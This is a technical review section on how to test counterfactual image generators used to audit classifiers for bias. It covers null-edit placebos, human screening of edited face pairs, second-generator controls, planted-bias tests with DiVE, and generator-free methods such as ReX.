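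### Placebo edits and other tests of the generator

Monteiro and colleagues derive three tests from the mathematical definition of a counterfactual. T(x, a, a′) is the picture produced by changing the attributes of x from a to a′.

- *Composition:* changing nothing should return the same picture, so T(x, a, a) should equal x.
- *Reversibility:* making an edit and then undoing it should also return x.
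- *Effectiveness:* after the edit, the picture should show the attributes a′, as judged by a separate predictor.

The composition test serves as a control by applying a null edit, which should leave the image unchanged. Repeating the edit makes small losses visible. For a VAE trained on independent colours, the average pixel distance from the original digit was 5.98 after one null edit and 17.36 after ten. The latter is close to the 19.04 of a model that ignores the original and draws a new digit with the requested attributes.

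Such placebos mostly detect reconstruction error, which an auditor already accounts for by comparing the edit with the copy. They can also give a useless generator high scores. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. When Monteiro and colleagues tested such a model, its pictures showed the requested digit 10.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten digits.

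A stricter placebo would move the latent code by the same distance in a random direction. If random steps typically shift the classifier's score by 0.05, a shift of 0.06 from the hair edit is unremarkable. The random steps should also change the picture about as much as the hair edit does, since many directions in latent space hardly change it.

Guided diffusion models complicate the null edit. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition from its evaluation as ill-defined for these models, presumably because guidance exaggerates the requested attributes even when the picture already has them. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses the inverted and regenerated photograph as the null edit for a text-to-image diffusion editor. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) applies the null edit to whole brain scans, both once and ten times in a row.

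*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one at a time with the same edits made together. A GAN audit that only adds directions to a latent code passes this test automatically, because the order of addition makes no difference. The test is informative if the audit re-encodes the image between edits or the generator takes attribute labels as input.

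Effectiveness is measured with a predictor, and a predictor trained on the same biased data as the generator can make the same mistakes. On the coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues' predictors classified 99.2% of digits correctly and had a colour error of 1.4 points when trained on clean data. When trained on the biased data, with 1% exceptions, they classified 90.7% correctly and had a colour error of 6.3 points. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a biased predictor may be good enough for choosing a generator, but it would be poorly suited to subtracting a side effect as small as 0.06.

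The tests also involve a trade-off, since improving the result on one can worsen the result on another. On 64×64-pixel faces, Monteiro and colleagues used a model with 42 layers of latent variables. When they kept all 42 layers from the original photograph, the edited picture stayed close to it (a distance of 3.7), but a predictor of smiling agreed less often with the requested edit (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). Keeping only eight layers raised the F1 score to 0.93 but increased the distance to 20.9.

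*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) adds measures of realism and of minimality, meaning that the edit changes nothing it doesn't have to. It drops reversibility because some edits cannot be undone. Hierarchical VAEs, which store information at several levels of detail, did best on most datasets and measures. This may be partly because they produce the edited image by rescaling and shifting the original's pixels, whereas a GAN has to pass everything through the latent code. The GANs needed extra fine-tuning on every dataset to stay close to the original. However, the face images were only 64 pixels wide, so these results are weak evidence against the StyleGAN generators that most auditors have used.

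Melistas and colleagues also give an example of a bad edit, in which a man is turned into a woman who still has a beard. They want the edit to remove the beard because their causal graph has an arrow from gender to beard. But an auditor who wants to know how a classifier responds to face shape alone needs the picture they reject. The auditor therefore has to decide what the edit should hold fixed before using any test of the generator to judge which accompanying changes are faults.

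### What human screening keeps and discards

Jung and colleagues did the most thorough screening of edited photographs. Besides their 720 CelebA photographs, they used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in 632 photographs from LFW, another collection of faces. Five annotators judged each pair of pictures using a written guide, checking nine features, including facial hair, the jawline and the hairline, and whether everything else had stayed the same. The researchers kept a pair if at least three annotators approved it.

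In LFW only 144 pairs passed screening, an even smaller share than the 230 in CelebA. An auditor who used the editor's output unscreened would have tested the classifier mostly on bad edits. Screening is also cheap; Jung and colleagues paid participants $360 in total.

The failures were not evenly spread. In CelebA, annotators rejected 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. The original set was balanced, so about two thirds of the surviving pairs show a woman edited to look like a man. If the classifier responds differently to edits in the two directions, the overall flip rate mostly reflects one of them, and an auditor should report both. (For LFW, the paper gives rejection rates of 70% and 69%. These would leave about 190 pairs, not 144, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

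The annotators also accepted pairs with one known side effect. InstructPix2Pix tends to remove makeup when it makes a woman look like a man. Rejecting every such pair would have discarded too many, so Jung and colleagues added makeup to the list of permitted changes. The classifier tested on LFW detects smiles, and makeup changed many labels in the smile audit, so changes in makeup may explain part of the 18.06% flip rate on the LFW pairs.

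A second panel of five people checked the surviving pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the apparent sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. They judged that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs, averaged over the three attributes.

The averages don't show how often each attribute changed, which is what an auditor most needs to know. An average of 93.8% over three attributes means that the three failure rates add up to nearly 19%. If all the failures involved smiling, the smile would have changed in nearly 19% of the LFW pairs, which is as large as the flip rate, and the classifier could have been right every time. The same calculation for blond hair in CelebA gives 12%, against a flip rate of 10.26%. Such an extreme is unlikely, but separate figures for each attribute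 would rule it out. The annotators also saw the original photograph's labels while they judged the edited photograph, which may have encouraged them to answer "unchanged".

Faulty pairs do less harm in training than in an audit, where every faulty pair that flips the classifier's prediction counts toward the result. In a test with small pictures of animals and vehicles, Jung and colleagues deliberately spoiled 60% of the edited pairs used to retrain a classifier. The gap between groups was 14.9 points, compared with 7.3 when all the pairs were good and 27.5 without retraining.

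### Trying a second generator

If a hair edit raises the classifier's score by 0.12 with one generator and by 0.03 with another, the generators are changing the hair by different amounts, or at least one of them is also changing something else. Raters can compare the two sets of pictures to look for the difference, and might find an attribute nobody had thought to measure.

Agreement between two generators is harder to interpret, because two generators trained on celebrity photographs will probably both have learned to associate long hair on men with beards. The control works best if the generators were trained on different photographs, or if the second method doesn't learn from photographs at all, as when Muthukumar and colleagues brightened skin pixels directly.

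Nobody has run this control properly on the skin-tone question. The audits with StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 reached different conclusions, but they also tested different classifiers on different faces. To learn whether the generator caused the difference, an auditor would have to use the same classifiers and starting faces with both generators.

### Classifiers with a planted bias

Besides checking the pictures, an auditor can test the whole procedure by running it on two classifiers, one with a known fault and one without that fault.

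*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called DiVE, which encodes a photograph as 128 numbers with a VAE and searches for changes to them that flip the classifier's prediction. One penalty keeps the edited picture close to the original, and another stops the method from returning several versions of the same edit. DiVE can also freeze the numbers that influence the classifier most, because for a smile classifier these usually control the smile itself.

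The planted-bias test used two smile classifiers, one trained on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and another trained without this bias. It compared DiVE with two earlier methods, Progressive Exaggeration and an improved version of xGEM. Each method edited faces until the smile prediction flipped, and a separate network judged whether the apparent gender had changed too. The confounding metric is the share of flipped faces whose apparent gender also changed. It should be high for the biased classifier and close to zero for the other. The last column was calculated by subtraction and is not in the DiVE paper.

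| Edit towards | Method | Biased classifier | Unbiased classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Progressive Exaggeration | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Smiling | xGEM+ | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Smiling | DiVE | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Not smiling | Progressive Exaggeration | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Not smiling | xGEM+ | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Not smiling | DiVE | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

All three methods detected the planted bias. But DiVE also changed the apparent gender in 7% to 10% of cases when the classifier had no planted bias. Most of these changes presumably come from the generator or from the network that judged gender. Without the unbiased classifier for comparison, an auditor could have reported them as a small gender bias. The difference between the columns is the better measure, and by that measure xGEM+ beats DiVE in one direction but clearly loses in the other.

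Rodríguez and colleagues grade the methods against what they call the ground truth, the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women. The gap was 0.75 for smiling and 0.67 for not smiling in the biased classifier, and 0.04 and 0.00 in the unbiased one. This confirms that planting the bias worked, but the gap is in a different unit from the methods' scores, so DiVE's score of 0.22 against 0.75 doesn't mean that it found 29% of the bias. Even a heavily biased classifier may respond to a broader smile, and a method can flip the label that way without changing the gender.

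In the same paper, each edit that flipped a youth classifier's decision altered an average of 4.8 attributes with DiVE and 6.9 with xGEM+, as measured by a network trained on VGGFace2, a large face-recognition dataset. Rodríguez and colleagues chose that dataset because a network trained on it was less likely to share the classifier's biases. When 20 people judged the edited pictures, however, the correlation between their answers and the network's was only 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method. The researchers had deliberately included faces the network was unsure about, which lowers the correlation, but the result is still weak support for replacing human raters with a network.

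A separate DiVE experiment tested the problem of shared training data on small black-and-white pictures of letters. The VAE learned from 32 letters, and the classifier had to recognise 16 others, each shown in its own set of fonts. DiVE still found changes of style that fooled the classifier without changing the letter. So a generator can expose a classifier's shortcuts without learning from the classifier's training pictures, at least when the pictures are this simple.

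A planted-bias test is cleaner when the edits are fixed in advance, as in the smile audit, because both classifiers then receive identical pictures. A side effect of the edits cancels out if it moves both scores equally, but not if the biased classifier responds to it more strongly. For example, a classifier that has learned to use gender will probably react to makeup as well.

The planted bias in this study was also extreme, since few real classifiers are 75 points less accurate on one sex. An auditor who wants to know whether the procedure can detect an effect of 0.06 would have to plant weaker biases of several strengths and see which ones it finds.

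### Auditing without a generator

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* reduces bias with adversarial images, which need no generator. An adversarial change is nearly invisible, so it can't add a beard or earrings. But a person also can't confirm which attribute has changed, and has to trust a network's response. Adversarial changes designed for one network often fool others too, so when the score moves, the classifier may be responding to the attribute or only to the perturbation, and the picture doesn't show which. This matters less in retraining, where the aim is a classifier that performs better on real photographs, than in an audit, where the picture is the evidence.

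*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* objects that an edit may reflect the generator instead of the classifier, and offers some evidence. A GAN that turned "healthy" images into "diseased" ones produced images that resembled each other much more than the originals did. It had apparently learned one transformation that changed the classifier's prediction and applied it to every image.

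The alternative starts with a tool called ReX, which finds the pixels responsible for a "diseased" label. It divides an image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them, and checks which of the altered images keep the label. It then subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process many times from different starting divisions. ReX uses the results to rank the pixels and extract a small set that is enough by itself to produce the label. A stricter version also requires that removing the set changes the label.

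The method then shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards the brightness of those pixels, without randomness or training. A user can also confine the patch to one anatomical structure to test whether changing that structure alone is enough.

The researchers tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. The stricter version flipped the label on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. It beat a GAN and a diffusion model at small distances. On the skin photographs, both generative methods flipped more labels when larger changes were allowed, though often by replacing much of the picture.

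Closeness to the original scan is a questionable standard for this comparison, because an ordinary adversarial attack would probably stay even closer. Restricting the edit to one patch with borrowed values makes a hidden pattern less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the change means anything to a doctor. The method keeps the brightness values of the diseased pixels but discards their arrangement, so the edited scan contains a lighter or darker patch rather than a tumour with a recognisable shape and edge. A flipped prediction shows that the classifier labels such a patch as disease, but it doesn't show how the classifier responds to real tumours.

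Removing the generator doesn't remove every confound either. ReX usually sets pixels to zero, so it ranks them by how the classifier responds to partly blacked-out scans, which are also unlike anything in normal use. The edits can borrow only from diseased images in the reference set, so the method can't test for any form of the disease missing from that set. The researchers don't yet know whether clinicians find the pictures useful for auditing.
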